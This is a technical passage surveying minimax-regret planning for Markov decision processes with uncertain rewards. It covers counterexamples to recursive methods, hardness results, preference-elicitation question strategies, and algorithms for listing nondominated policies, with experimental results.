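To minimise max regret, Rigter and colleagues choose the action in each state that minimises the largest possible value of the bracket. The adversary may pick new costs and transition probabilities at every step. Rigter and colleagues state that this procedure is exact when the uncertainties are independent, but there is a small counterexample.

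A robot has to leave a building. It can use a side door, which costs either 0 or 12, or walk to a hall at no cost and take the left or the right exit, each of which costs either 0 or 10. The three costs are independent. The side door has a max regret of 12. Walking to the hall and taking the left exit has a max regret of 10, because that route costs at most 10 and no route costs less than 0. But the recursion gives the hall a value of 20, because it adds two losses that cannot occur together. Entering the hall loses 10 only if the side door is free and both exits cost 10, while taking the left exit loses 10 only if the right exit is free. The recursion therefore selects the side door, even though its max regret is higher.

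The right exit cannot cost both 10 and 0. Although the costs are independent, V* depends on all of them, so the gaps in different states are linked. The recursion gives an upper bound on regret, but it may lead to the wrong policy.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when transition probabilities are uncertain, finding the policy with the smallest max regret is NP-hard even if the uncertainties are independent. By contrast, independence usually makes maximin much easier to compute.

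Rigter and colleagues have a more flexible version for dependent uncertainties, in which the adversary must keep the same MDP for n steps before changing it. Multiplying n by a whole number never worsens the best achievable upper limit, and as n grows the problem approaches true minimax regret. In the building example, n = 2 covers the whole trip and removes the mistake. However, each stretch of n steps requires a larger mixed-integer program, whose size can grow exponentially with n. They tested the method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater glider navigation, where the possible MDPs were 12 hourly forecasts of the ocean currents. Larger values of n substantially improved the results.

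### When the transitions are uncertain too

The linear program requires fixed transition probabilities. If they vary, a policy has different visitation frequencies in each possible MDP, so a single f no longer describes it.

The largest difference in value between two policies also need not occur at a corner. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, the values of two policies depend on the probability x of an uncertain move, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The difference between the values is x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This is zero at both ends of the range, so checking only those would make the policies look equally good, but it rises to about 0.07 near x = 0.54. The difference is not linear in x because the first policy can return to the same uncertain move.

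One response is to work with a sample of complete MDPs. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, look for the policy with the smallest max regret over such a sample. Each MDP in it has its own transitions and rewards, so any links between them are preserved. The policy's value in each MDP involves products of an action's probability, π, and the value v of taking that action. If the policy is deterministic, π is 0 or 1, and yes-or-no variables can represent the product exactly. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues use the identity

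π·v = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²

and approximate each square by a series of straight lines. More lines give a smaller error, for which they derive a limit, but also a larger program.

The sample has to be small, so they draw many MDPs and keep those whose optimal policies disagree the most. In a disaster-rescue problem, where the positions of obstacles and rewards vary between maps, 15 maps chosen this way gave a max regret within 10% of that on 250 test maps. This is good evidence that the sample was representative, but a sample cannot guarantee the result for every possible MDP. Randomising helped here as well, and on the smallest grid, with nine states, the randomised policy had a max regret of 1.85 on the test maps, against 2.27 for the deterministic one.

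Beyond 24 states, the mixed-integer program could not get within 5% of the optimum in an hour, so Ahmed and colleagues also tried simpler substitutes for regret. One of these, cumulative expected myopic regret, adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls short of the best immediate reward in the same state. Because this measure doesn't depend on V*, dynamic programming can minimise it when the uncertainties are independent. But it can be badly misleading. In a corridor of three cells where only the last has a reward, worth 1 or 2, every action in the first cell has the same immediate reward of zero, so standing still there forever has no myopic regret.

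Their other substitute, one-step regret, led to a policy that no change at a single time step can improve. The algorithm starts from a random policy and adjusts one time step after another, solving a small linear program each time. It may stop at a policy that is only locally best, so they ran it from ten starting points when comparing regret. With 100 states, it took about five and a half minutes and reached a max regret of 1.413 on the test maps. The mixed-integer program had reached 1.428 when it hit its one-hour limit.

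The exact problem can still be hard with a finite list. With fixed transitions, a list of 20 reward functions meant 20 linear constraints. But Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard when the transitions differ. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

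They build one MDP for each clause. Its states are the variables in order, and in each state the policy sets that variable to true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, the run ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise it moves to the next variable, and it earns nothing if no choice satisfies the clause. Ignoring discounting, each MDP is easy to solve on its own and has a best value of 1. But the same policy must be used in all of them, and it has zero regret in every MDP exactly when its choices satisfy every clause.

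Lutz and colleagues also developed an exact search for deterministic policies, which rules out whole groups of policies at a time. Within five minutes per problem, it proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues. In a taxi problem with 501 states, it found a policy with a max regret of 12.5, compared with 38.9 for the three-step version of Rigter and colleagues' method. All the methods in this comparison were limited to one fixed action per state, which excludes random choices and the time-dependent choices that Rigter and colleagues credit for much of their method's strength.

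## Which question should be asked next, and how many are needed?

Minimising max regret gives the delivery robot a policy of tossing a coin between A and B, and a guarantee that it loses at most 3 on average. If the user can accept that loss, no more questions are needed. If not, the software needs to learn more about the rewards. The calculation has already produced a witness, the reward function under which the loss reaches 3. This is a good clue to which reward to ask about next.

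### Bound queries and standard gambles

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* relies on one kind of question, the bound query: "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?" Here s is a state, a is an action, and b lies between the current lower and upper bounds on that reward. A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. If R starts as a box, with a separate interval for each reward, every answer leaves a smaller box. No answer can contradict an earlier one, because b is always inside the interval that the earlier answers left. A user can also reply "I'm not sure", which the software can take to mean that the reward is within a small distance ε of b.

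The question still contains a number, and people's trouble with numbers was the reason for the method in the first place. The standard gamble, which Wang and Boutilier used for one-shot decisions, turns it into a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over two reference outcomes, one at least as good as anything in the problem and one at least as bad. If their rewards are r_best and r_worst, the lottery should give the better one with probability

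l = (b − r_worst) / (r_best − r_worst)

The lottery gives the best outcome with a probability equal to b's position on the scale from worst (0) to best (1), and the worst outcome otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore b, so a user who prefers the certain outcome to the lottery assigns that outcome a reward of at least b.

Suppose the reward scale runs from −20 for a smashed parcel to 10 for a gift from a delighted customer. To find out whether delivery A is worth at least 5, the software asks whether the user would rather have A for certain or a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the gift and a 1/6 chance of the smashed parcel. To test a bound of 7.5, it raises the chance of the gift to 11/12.

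The 10 and the −20 can be set by convention. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same constant to all of them, because the visitation frequencies of every policy have the same total. The two reference outcomes therefore only fix the scale, as freezing and boiling water do for temperature. They also give max regret a meaning, since a loss of 3 is a tenth of the difference between the gift and the smashed parcel.

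The reference outcomes must stay the same from one question to the next, or the answers will be on different scales. This needs more care when the user's utility is a sum of several parts and each question covers only one part. Boutilier and colleagues suggest a few extra calibration questions for such cases. Boutilier (2012) criticises earlier regret-based work on these utility functions for ignoring key semantic issues.

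In an MDP, the gamble must also concern a single step, with everything afterwards held fixed. Otherwise the user may value picking up the soap for the clean hands that follow. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their model doesn't address this confusion between reward and long-term value. Other kinds of question separate the two better, and people's answers to gambles are also biased.

### The elicitation loop

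The software alternates between planning and asking:

1. Find the policy with the smallest max regret over R, together with its witness.
2. If the max regret is no more than an acceptable level τ, stop and use the policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a state and action, and ask whether the reward there is at least the midpoint of its current interval.
4. Replace the lower or upper bound with the midpoint, according to the answer, and return to step 1.

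Minimax regret can never rise during this process, because each answer can only remove reward functions from R, the set from which the adversary chooses.

With τ = 0, the loop continues until the software has a provably optimal policy. A larger τ reduces the number of questions. Boutilier and colleagues also mention stopping when further improvement is no longer worth the user's effort, which is probably closer to what users want. But this requires someone to express the effort of answering a question in the same units as the rewards.

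### Where to ask

Both of the strategies that Regan and Boutilier tested use the gap between a reward's bounds:

Δ(s,a) = max_{r in R} r(s,a) − min_{r in R} r(s,a)

The halve-largest-gap strategy queries the state-action pair with the largest Δ(s,a). It doesn't use the transition probabilities or the current policy, so it needs minimax regret only as a stopping criterion.

The current-solution strategy weights each gap by how much the reward matters at the moment. If f is the policy with the smallest max regret and g is the witness policy, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

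max{ f(s,a)·Δ(s,a), g(s,a)·Δ(s,a) }

In the delivery problem, A's reward is in [0, 10], B's in [4, 6] and C's in [−20, 0]. The current policy delivers A or B with probability 1/2 each. The table uses the witness in which A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, so the witness policy always delivers A.

| Delivery | Gap | Weighted gap | Question at the midpoint | Minimax regret after yes | Minimax regret after no |
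|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Is A worth at least 5? | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | Is B worth at least 5? | 30/11 | 30/11 |
| C | 20 | 0 | Is C worth at least −10? | 3 | 3 |

Halving the largest gap means asking about C. That question is useless because B is always better than C, so the robot would not deliver C whatever the answer. Afterwards, C's gap is 10, the same as A's, and the software wastes a second question if it breaks the tie in favour of C.

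The current-solution strategy asks about A. It would also ask about A with the other witness, since A's weighted gap would then be 5 and B's 2. Either answer to that question cuts minimax regret from 3 to about 0.86, while asking about B would only reduce it to about 2.73.

An answer of no helps because A can no longer be worth 10, which rules out the witness. An answer of yes leaves the witness in place, so the coin toss could still lose 3 if A is worth 10. But yes rules out A being worth nothing, so the robot can deliver A more often. If it delivers A with probability 6/7, it loses 6/7 both when A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 and when A is worth 5 and B is worth 6.

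If the user has said yes, the strategy next asks whether A is worth at least 7.5. A second yes reduces minimax regret to zero, because B is worth at most 6. The robot should then deliver A, and no further information could change that, even though more than three-quarters of the original uncertainty remains. The intervals for A, B and C still have widths of 2.5, 2 and 20, which add up to 24.5 of the original 32.

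### Rewards that neither policy visits

Regan and Boutilier justify the weights with the intuition that asking about a reward will not reduce minimax regret if the reward affects the value of neither f nor g.

Asking about r(s,a) cannot reduce the current policy's max regret if f(s,a) and g(s,a) are both zero. The max regret is r·g − r·f, where r is the witness reward function, so r(s,a) is multiplied by zero in both terms. Whatever the user answers, the adversary can move r(s,a) into its new interval and leave every other reward alone without changing r·g − r·f.

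The argument doesn't rule out that a different policy becomes attractive. Suppose another robot must choose one place to deliver: north, south or town. North and south are each worth anything from 0 to 10, and town is worth exactly 5. The robot chooses town, which has a max regret of 5, because north and south each have a max regret of 10. In one witness, south is worth 10, and neither the chosen policy nor the witness policy goes north. But if the user says that north is worth at least 7.5, going north has a max regret of only 2.5, and minimax regret is halved. The intuition is a good guide to where answers are likely to help, but it doesn't always hold for minimax regret.

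### What a one-step rule can miss

A more ambitious approach is to calculate how much each possible question would reduce minimax regret and ask the best one. Wang and Boutilier did this for one-shot decisions, choosing both the outcome to ask about and the bound b. They compared three ways of scoring a question, and the example of the robot that can go north, south or into town shows how each behaves.

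One rule scores a question by the improvement from its less helpful answer. Here every question scores zero, because a no about north leaves open that south is worth 10, and vice versa, so the questioning stops immediately. Another rule takes the plain average of the improvements from yes and no. It selects "Is north worth at least 10?" because a yes would settle everything. But a yes is almost impossible, and the software learns nothing from a no, so the rule selects the same question again. The remaining rule weights the two improvements by how likely the answers are, assuming that every value in the interval is equally likely. It selects the sensible question "Is north worth at least 7.5?"

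These failures also appeared in the simulated auctions with 27 decisions. The worst-case rule stalled after at most five questions in every run, with an average max regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain average left max regret at 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than asking at random. Weighting by likelihood reduced this to about 0.04. Wang and Boutilier proved that this rule cannot stall, because some question has a positive expected improvement whenever minimax regret is positive. The probabilities affect only the choice of question, so a bad assumption leads to extra questions but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

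However, a rule that looks only one answer ahead can miss a better plan. The question "Is north worth at least 5?" leaves minimax regret at 5 after either answer, so all three rules assign it no value. But if the software then asks the same question about south, minimax regret falls to zero for three of the four possible pairs of answers and stays at 5 only if both answers are yes. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, this plan leaves an average minimax regret of 1.25 after two questions, compared with about 1.56 for starting with the 7.5 question and continuing with the best follow-up.

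The current-solution strategy would begin with one of the questions at 5, because it doesn't predict regret. It uses only gaps and visits, and always cuts in the middle. That happened to work well here, but the middle can also be a poor place to cut. After the first yes in the original delivery problem, A is worth between 5 and 10, and the strategy asks about 7.5. Asking about 6, B's upper bound, would be better. A yes to either question settles the matter, and the user is at least as likely to say yes to 6 as to 7.5. After a no, minimax regret is 2/3 for the question about 6 and 7/9 for the one about 7.5.

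Planning the whole series of questions would avoid these mistakes. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats choosing the questions as a sequential decision problem, in which the software weighs the effort of asking against the quality of the final decision. The user's utility function is a hidden state, and each answer reveals a little about it. Because the states and actions are continuous, standard methods for such problems don't apply.

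The simple current-solution strategy may do nearly as well as a more thorough one. On 45 small random choice problems, Boutilier and colleagues compared it with the best one-step rule for midpoint questions, which calculates the average improvement from every possible question and asks the best one. The two reduced max regret at very similar rates, though the comparison doesn't show how close either rule is to the best plan for a whole sequence of questions. Halve-largest-gap did badly in the same tests, partly because it asked about combinations of features that no available product had.

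### Limits on the number of questions

Halve-largest-gap may waste questions, but it comes with a worst-case limit on how many it needs. Boutilier and colleagues proved one for one-shot choices, and a similar argument works for MDPs. Let r_up be the reward function with every reward at its upper bound, f the best policy for r_up, and D the largest gap. Then for any policy g and any r in R,

r·g ≤ r_up·g ≤ r_up·f ≤ r·f + D/(1 − γ)

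The last step holds because no reward is more than D below its upper bound, and f's frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). Minimax regret is therefore at most D/(1 − γ). With N rewards, N questions are enough to halve D, since each question halves whichever gap is largest at the time.

For example, with 50 rewards, each with a gap of 1, and a discount factor of 0.95, D must fall to 0.005 to guarantee regret of at most 0.1. That takes eight rounds of halving, or 400 questions.

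The current-solution strategy can't get stuck either, if the software computes minimax regret exactly. Suppose minimax regret is δ, so that g beats f by δ under the witness r. Since no policy has a max regret below δ, there is some r′ in R under which g falls at least δ short of the best policy. Under r′, f falls at most δ short, so g does no better than f there. The advantage of g over f therefore grows by at least δ from r′ to r. Each reward contributes at most its weighted gap to this growth, so the weighted gaps add up to at least δ, and the largest is at least δ/N. As long as regret remains above τ, the strategy has a gap of at least a certain size to halve, which can happen only a limited number of times. In the same example, the limit is 14 questions per reward, or 700 in total.

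These figures are far too pessimistic to be useful forecasts. A counting argument gives a lower bound. Each answer is either yes or no, so k questions can distinguish at most 2^k cases. With ten states and five actions, there are nearly ten million deterministic policies. If any of them could be the only optimal one, no strategy could always identify it in fewer than 24 questions. The initial bounds usually rule out many policies, so the true minimum could be lower.

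Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that minimax regret limits the loss after the user has answered but sets no limit in advance on the number of questions. Their objection concerns a version for one-shot choices, which they tested with questions that compare two outcomes. Limits do exist for bound queries with exact answers, but a limit of 700 questions is of little use to someone who wants to know how long the session will last.

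### The experiments of 2009

To see how many questions the method needs, Regan and Boutilier ran it on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and 50 unknown rewards. Each action could lead to only a few states. They drew the true rewards at random from a fixed interval and gave each one random bounds. A program with access to the true rewards answered the questions.

"Regret-based reward elicitation for Markov decision processes" tested both strategies with policies computed by minimax regret and by maximin. For maximin, the current-solution strategy weights the gaps by the maximin policy's visits. The experiments recorded the policy's worst-case value, max regret, and true regret after every answer. True regret is the loss under the actual rewards stored in the program.

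Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy performed best. On average, it reduced max regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already near-optimal under the true rewards after fewer than 50 questions. The rest mostly served to prove that the policy was near-optimal, as in Wang and Boutilier's auctions. A user who doesn't need proof could stop after about half the questions, but the software can't detect when that point has been reached because it can't observe true regret.

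At the end, the current-solution strategy had left 67.8% of the initial total length of the reward intervals, compared with 15.6% for halve-largest-gap. Halve-largest-gap had therefore removed far more uncertainty about the rewards, but it had reduced regret less. The current-solution strategy queried a few state-action pairs up to eight times and most not at all. This makes sense because a deterministic policy in a ten-state MDP visits at most ten of the 50 pairs, and the policy and the witness together give positive weight to only about 20 at any moment.

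Those eight questions would be hard for a person to answer, though the program could answer them without difficulty. By the eighth, the interval is 1/128 of its original width, and the user must say whether the reward is in its upper or lower half. If the interval originally covered the whole scale between the two reference outcomes, the user would have to locate the right lottery within a range of less than one percentage point.

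Regan and Boutilier were somewhat surprised that, except at the very beginning, their method also beat maximin on worst-case value, which is what maximin maximises. The delivery problem suggests how this can happen. Maximin chooses B, so only B's gap has positive weight, and the software keeps asking about B and never about A. Since B is worth at most 6, the software can never guarantee more than 6. If A is in fact worth 8, the regret-based method guarantees 7.5 after two questions about A. Although maximin makes the best use of the current bounds, it gives the software no reason to ask about an option that looks bad in the worst case but might be excellent.

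### A larger problem with more structure

The other test problem was allocating computing resources to two servers as their clients' demand changes. Each server had three demand levels, giving nine combinations, and there were ten ways to distribute up to three units of resource, so the problem had 90 states. The actions were the ten possible new allocations, which makes 900 state-action pairs. The "user" was a server, which computed its answers by optimisation and simulation.

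With the current-solution strategy, max regret and true regret both fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which is fewer than one question for every four pairs. The questions covered 106.5 different pairs on average, or about 12% of the total. The maximin variant's questions covered just over 68% of the pairs, but the variant did worse on all three measures. The max regret figures come from the linear relaxation and could be somewhat too low, but the true regret figures don't depend on it.

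Apart from the penalty for moving resources, 24 numbers determine the rewards of all 900 pairs, so the problem is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. Each server's utility depends only on its own demand level and on whether it has zero, one, two or three units, which makes 12 numbers per server. The experiment still gave each pair its own interval, as in the random MDPs. The 200 questions amount to more than eight for each of the 24 numbers, which is much less impressive than 200 questions for 900 pairs.

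An elicitation method that used this structure could learn about many pairs from a single answer. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed question strategies for rewards that are sums of separate parts and tested them on autonomic computing and assistive technology.

Assuming exact answers is reasonable for the servers, because a simulation can return a precise number. The 2009 experiments establish much less about people, because all the users were programs that made no mistakes and never got tired or changed their minds. The problems were also small, and 20 random MDPs do not represent the tasks people would want to delegate.

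### How many questions people will answer

Zilberstein and colleagues provide some evidence about how many questions people will answer, although they used a different method. They studied how people weigh six goals of a heart transplant system, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system and asked which was better, with "too close to call" as a third option. The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the study excluded them.

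In simulations with six random weights, their method needed fewer questions than minimax regret. But the task was to recover the weights to within 0.05, so that they could be reused as policies and patients change. To reach this accuracy, minimax regret had to fall to 0.00125 over every conceivable set of results, including those that no policy could produce. Regret-based elicitation reduces the number of questions mainly by ignoring such results, so the comparison is little evidence of how quickly that method finds a good policy for one fixed problem.

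If people need about 40 questions to express six weights, and some quit after eight, only someone with a strong reason to finish is likely to answer 100 questions about 50 rewards. An engineer configuring a system for years of use might have such a reason, but a caregiver setting up a handwashing device probably would not. The caregiver would benefit more from a good policy after ten questions than from an optimal one after 100.

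## Can the computation keep up while a person waits?

A caregiver answering questions about a handwashing device won't wait an hour between them. The current-solution strategy needs a new minimax regret policy after every answer, and the exact mixed-integer program takes too long on all but small MDPs. The linear relaxation is fast but can understate the possible loss. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier found a way to do most of the computation before the first question, by listing the policies that might turn out to be optimal.

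### Policies that could be optimal

A policy f is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function r in the feasible set R, meaning that r·f ≥ r·g for every policy g. In the delivery problem, always delivering A and always delivering B are both nondominated. Delivering C is dominated because B is worth more under every reward function in R.

A policy can be dominated even if no single other policy always beats it. Suppose a robot can go north, south or into town, and the rewards depend on one unknown number x between 0 and 10. North is worth x, south is worth 10 − x and town is worth 4. Town beats north when x is below 4 and beats south when x is above 6. But the better of the two is always worth at least 5, so town is never the best choice. If town were worth 6 instead, it would be the best choice whenever x is between 4 and 6.

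The adversary's policy is always nondominated. The adversary chooses r and g to make r·g − r·f as large as possible, and g affects only the first term. Whatever r is, the adversary therefore does best with a policy that is optimal for r, and such a policy is nondominated by definition. With a complete list of nondominated policies, finding the max regret of f takes one small linear program for each policy g on the list:

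maximise r·g − r·f, choosing r in R

Because g is fixed, the objective is linear in r, and the program needs no yes-or-no variables. The largest result is f's max regret. For the coin toss between A and B, the programs for A and B both give 3. The list needs to include only deterministic policies, since every reward function has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

Regan and Boutilier used these small programs in place of the mixed-integer step of constraint generation. On random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time once the list was ready. They also tested Xu and Mannor's method, which solves one large linear program in which the robot's policy is a mixture of the policies on the list. This method took more than 100 seconds when the list had over 1,000 policies.

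### The shape of the optimal value

Building the list is easier if we know how V(r), the value of the best policy for rewards r, changes with r. Each policy's value is linear in r, so V is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it convex and piecewise linear. In the two-state handwashing example, V follows the falling line for always prompting until the cost c of a prompt reaches 1, then the flat line for always waiting. Each piece of V belongs to a nondominated policy, while a dominated policy's value is below V everywhere.

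The optimal value has the same shape in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the decision maker can't see the current state and knows only the probability of each state. The value of a fixed plan is linear in these probabilities, so the optimal value is again the highest of many linear functions. Regan and Boutilier could therefore adapt POMDP algorithms by replacing the probabilities with rewards.

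*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how White and Kim, in 1980, turned a planning problem with several objectives into a POMDP whose hidden state includes which objective is the true one. The probability that an objective is the true one then serves as its weight.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the "convex hull" as the set of all policies that are optimal under some weighting. A "convex coverage set" is a subset that still includes an optimal policy for every weighting. This subset is enough to calculate max regret, and it can be much smaller than the full set because several policies may tie.

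### Building the list with πWitness

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, takes its name from a POMDP algorithm called Witness. (It has nothing to do with the witness in a max regret calculation.) It starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a policy f from the list, a state s and an action a. Form an adjusted policy that takes a first if the run starts in s, and otherwise follows f throughout.
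2. Solve a linear program to look for a reward function in R under which the adjusted policy beats every policy on the list.
3. If there is one, solve the ordinary MDP for that reward function and add its best policy to the list. Then repeat step 2 with the longer list.
4. Otherwise, try the next adjustment. Stop when no adjustment of any listed policy succeeds.

The list is then complete. Suppose instead that for some r in R, no listed policy is optimal, and let f be the best listed policy for r. By the standard policy improvement theorem, changing f's first action in some state must improve it. The adjusted policy beats f under r, so it beats the whole list, and step 2 would have found it. This argument assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

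*A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs* (Silva and Costa, 2011) corrected the published formula for the adjusted policy's visitation frequencies. The original formula gives too much weight to runs that start in s. With two equally likely starting states, it gives s a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2, so the test compares policies that start from different distributions.

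πWitness runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies it lists. Minimax regret is therefore easy to compute for any class of MDPs with few nondominated policies, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

### How long the list gets

The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. Regan and Boutilier first fixed the rewards to depend on two yes-or-no features of the state and increased the number of states from 4 to 64. The average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3.5 to 11. They then kept 64 states and varied the number of reward parameters:

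| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies, on average | Average time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of nondominated policies also depends on how the parameters enter the rewards. In the experiments of *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, 64 states and four parameters gave about 10,700 nondominated policies, roughly a thousand times as many as in the table. One likely reason is that Regan and Boutilier used two parameters for each yes-or-no feature, one for yes and one for no. Only the difference between the two can affect which policy is best, so their four parameters amount to two.

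This approach can't handle rewards that vary independently for every state and action, except in tiny MDPs. It suits problems like handwashing, where a few numbers determine thousands of rewards.

### What an incomplete list costs

With 6,000 policies on the list, each round of constraint generation requires solving 6,000 linear programs, and one question can take several rounds. A shorter list would be faster, but it might leave out the policy that reveals the largest regret.

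Let V′(r) be the value of the best listed policy for r, and let ε be the largest gap between V and V′ anywhere in R. If δ is the minimax regret computed with the short list, and f is the policy that achieves it, then

δ ≤ true minimax regret ≤ max regret of f ≤ δ + ε

The first inequality holds because the adversary has fewer policies to choose from. The last holds because a policy left off the list can beat the best listed one by at most ε. The max regret of f is therefore within ε of the minimum, a tighter bound than the 2ε that Regan and Boutilier state.

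Suppose town is worth 6 and the list contains only north and south. Then ε is 1, because at x = 5 town is worth 6 and the other two are worth 5. Omitting town does no harm here, because the list restricts only the adversary. The robot still goes to town, which has a max regret of 4. In Xu and Mannor's program, the robot could only mix north and south, with a max regret of at least 5.

Regan and Boutilier tested short lists on MDPs with 256 states and six reward parameters. They had πWitness prioritize the policies that had raised V′ the most, and they stopped it early. With 500 policies, the computed minimax regret was within 2% of the true value on average, and each computation took under 0.4 seconds. Finding the 500 policies took almost two hours, but the software can do that before the user arrives.

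However, measuring this error required computing the exact answer first. On a new problem, πWitness gives no value for ε, so the software could not offer the user a guarantee.

### Measuring the error at the corners

Regan and Boutilier published the nondominated region vertex algorithm in 2011, adapting it from a POMDP method by Hsien-Te Cheng. It calculates ε as it builds the list. Each listed policy is the best one on the list in some flat-sided region of R. Within that region, V′ is linear and V is convex, so the gap between them is convex and therefore largest at a corner.

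The algorithm therefore checks only corners. At each one it solves an ordinary MDP to find V and subtracts V′. It adds the best policy for the corner with the largest gap, works out the new regions, and stops when no gap exceeds a chosen limit. With town worth 6, it finds the whole list in three steps:

| List so far | Corners of the regions | Largest gap | Policy to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | x = 0, 10 | 10, at x = 10 | North |
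| South, north | x = 0, 5, 10 | 1, at x = 5 | Town |
| South, north, town | x = 0, 4, 6, 10 | 0 | None |

On random MDPs with 128 states, ε fell to well under 1% of its initial value with 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% with 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its speed advantage shrank as the number of reward parameters grew.

### Faster ways to find the policies

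πWitness slows down as the list grows, because each test compares an adjusted policy with every policy found so far. Oh and Kim's geometric traversal algorithm avoids this comparison. For each policy, it writes down the conditions on r under which no change of action would improve the policy. These conditions are the walls of the region where the policy is optimal. The algorithm then steps across each wall, solves the MDP for a reward function just beyond it, and looks up the resulting policy in a table to see whether it is new. The work for each policy doesn't depend on how many others the algorithm has found, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the list. In the experiments, this made it orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

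An approximate version follows random straight lines through R and collects the best policy for each region they cross. With 64 states and four reward parameters, it took 26 seconds to bring the error in minimax regret below 5%, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness, but it needed 730 policies rather than 72. The shorter list may be better for a person waiting between questions, because the software builds the list once but has to go through it after every answer.

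Silva and Costa's algorithm, πHull, assumes that the rewards are weighted sums of k features, such as a finished handwash or a spoken prompt. Each policy then corresponds to a point with k coordinates, which give the expected discounted number of times each feature occurs. If the weights can take any values, the nondominated policies are the corners of the convex hull of these points. πHull starts with a few corners. For each face of the shape they form, it chooses weights based on the face's outward direction, solves the MDP with those weights, and adds the result as a new corner if it lies beyond the face. If the weights are limited, it also checks that the ones it uses are feasible.

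On MDPs with 50 states and five actions, a version of πHull that examines only some of the faces in each round took at most a quarter as long per round as a modified πWitness, and the two algorithms produced about equally good lists. The number of dimensions is again the difficulty, because each new corner adds about 32 faces with five features but about a million with ten.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) presents a method that also moves from one policy to its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state's action. With 64 states and five actions, each policy has 256 neighbours, and the method uses the convex hull of the nondominated ones to choose which to visit.

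### Changing the list between questions

Each answer removes reward functions from R, and a policy that was optimal only for those functions becomes dominated. For example, the fourth delivery, D, drops off the list once the user says that A is worth no more than 8. Regan and Boutilier (2011) fill the freed space with new policies.

The software stores each policy with the reward function for which it first found that policy optimal. If that reward function is still in R, the policy stays. Otherwise, the software solves a small linear program to search for another reward function in R under which no other listed policy does better, and drops the policy if there isn't one. It then runs the region vertex algorithm on the smaller R to find replacements.

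The software can do all this while the user is thinking. If the update isn't ready in time, the software can use the list from a few questions ago. R has only shrunk since then, so the old value of ε is still a valid limit.

If the list never changes, ε can stop falling. Suppose x is really 5, town is worth 6, and the list contains only north and south. Town is then better than both by 1, however many questions the user answers about x. So ε never falls below 1, and the software can never guarantee a smaller loss.

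Regan and Boutilier tested the idea on a version of COACH, the system that prompts people with dementia. At each of the task's 14 steps, the device could do nothing, prompt the person at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call the caregiver. The state recorded the number of steps completed, the delay so far and whether a prompt had already failed. The MDP had 3,012 state-action pairs, but only 12 unknown numbers determined the rewards, which covered finishing the task, making progress, delays and prompts.

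They allowed one second for each minimax regret computation, which limited the list to less than 5% of all nondominated policies. They also assumed that the caregiver would take ten seconds to answer each question, and used this time to update the list. The questions were bound queries, chosen by a simpler current-solution strategy that weighted the gaps only by the current policy's visits. The results compare the guaranteed limit on loss, δ + ε, with its value before the first question:

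| | Fixed list | Adjusted list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed to reach 20% of the initial limit | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Lowest limit reached | About 18%, after roughly 40 questions | Zero, after about 60 questions |

Sixty questions, or about five for each reward parameter, is still a long session, but a caregiver who stopped after 12 would have a policy whose guaranteed limit on loss was a fifth of its original value. The policy's true loss may well have been below this limit, as it was in the 2009 experiments. The caregiver was simulated, so the experiment shows that the computation fits into ten-second pauses, but not that real caregivers would answer as quickly or consistently.

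A faster computer could go through a longer list in the same second. But in the 64-state MDPs, increasing the number of reward parameters from six to eight made the complete list eight times as long, so a few extra parameters could cancel much of the speedup.

### One list for many users

The initial list depends on the transition probabilities and the initial bounds, not on any user's answers, so it can be reused for many users. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy built an approximate list once and used it for 50 simulated users. Their method searches the list for the user's best policy rather than minimising max regret, and asks a question when it can't determine which of two policies the user would prefer. They compared it with interactive value iteration, which starts planning from scratch for each user.

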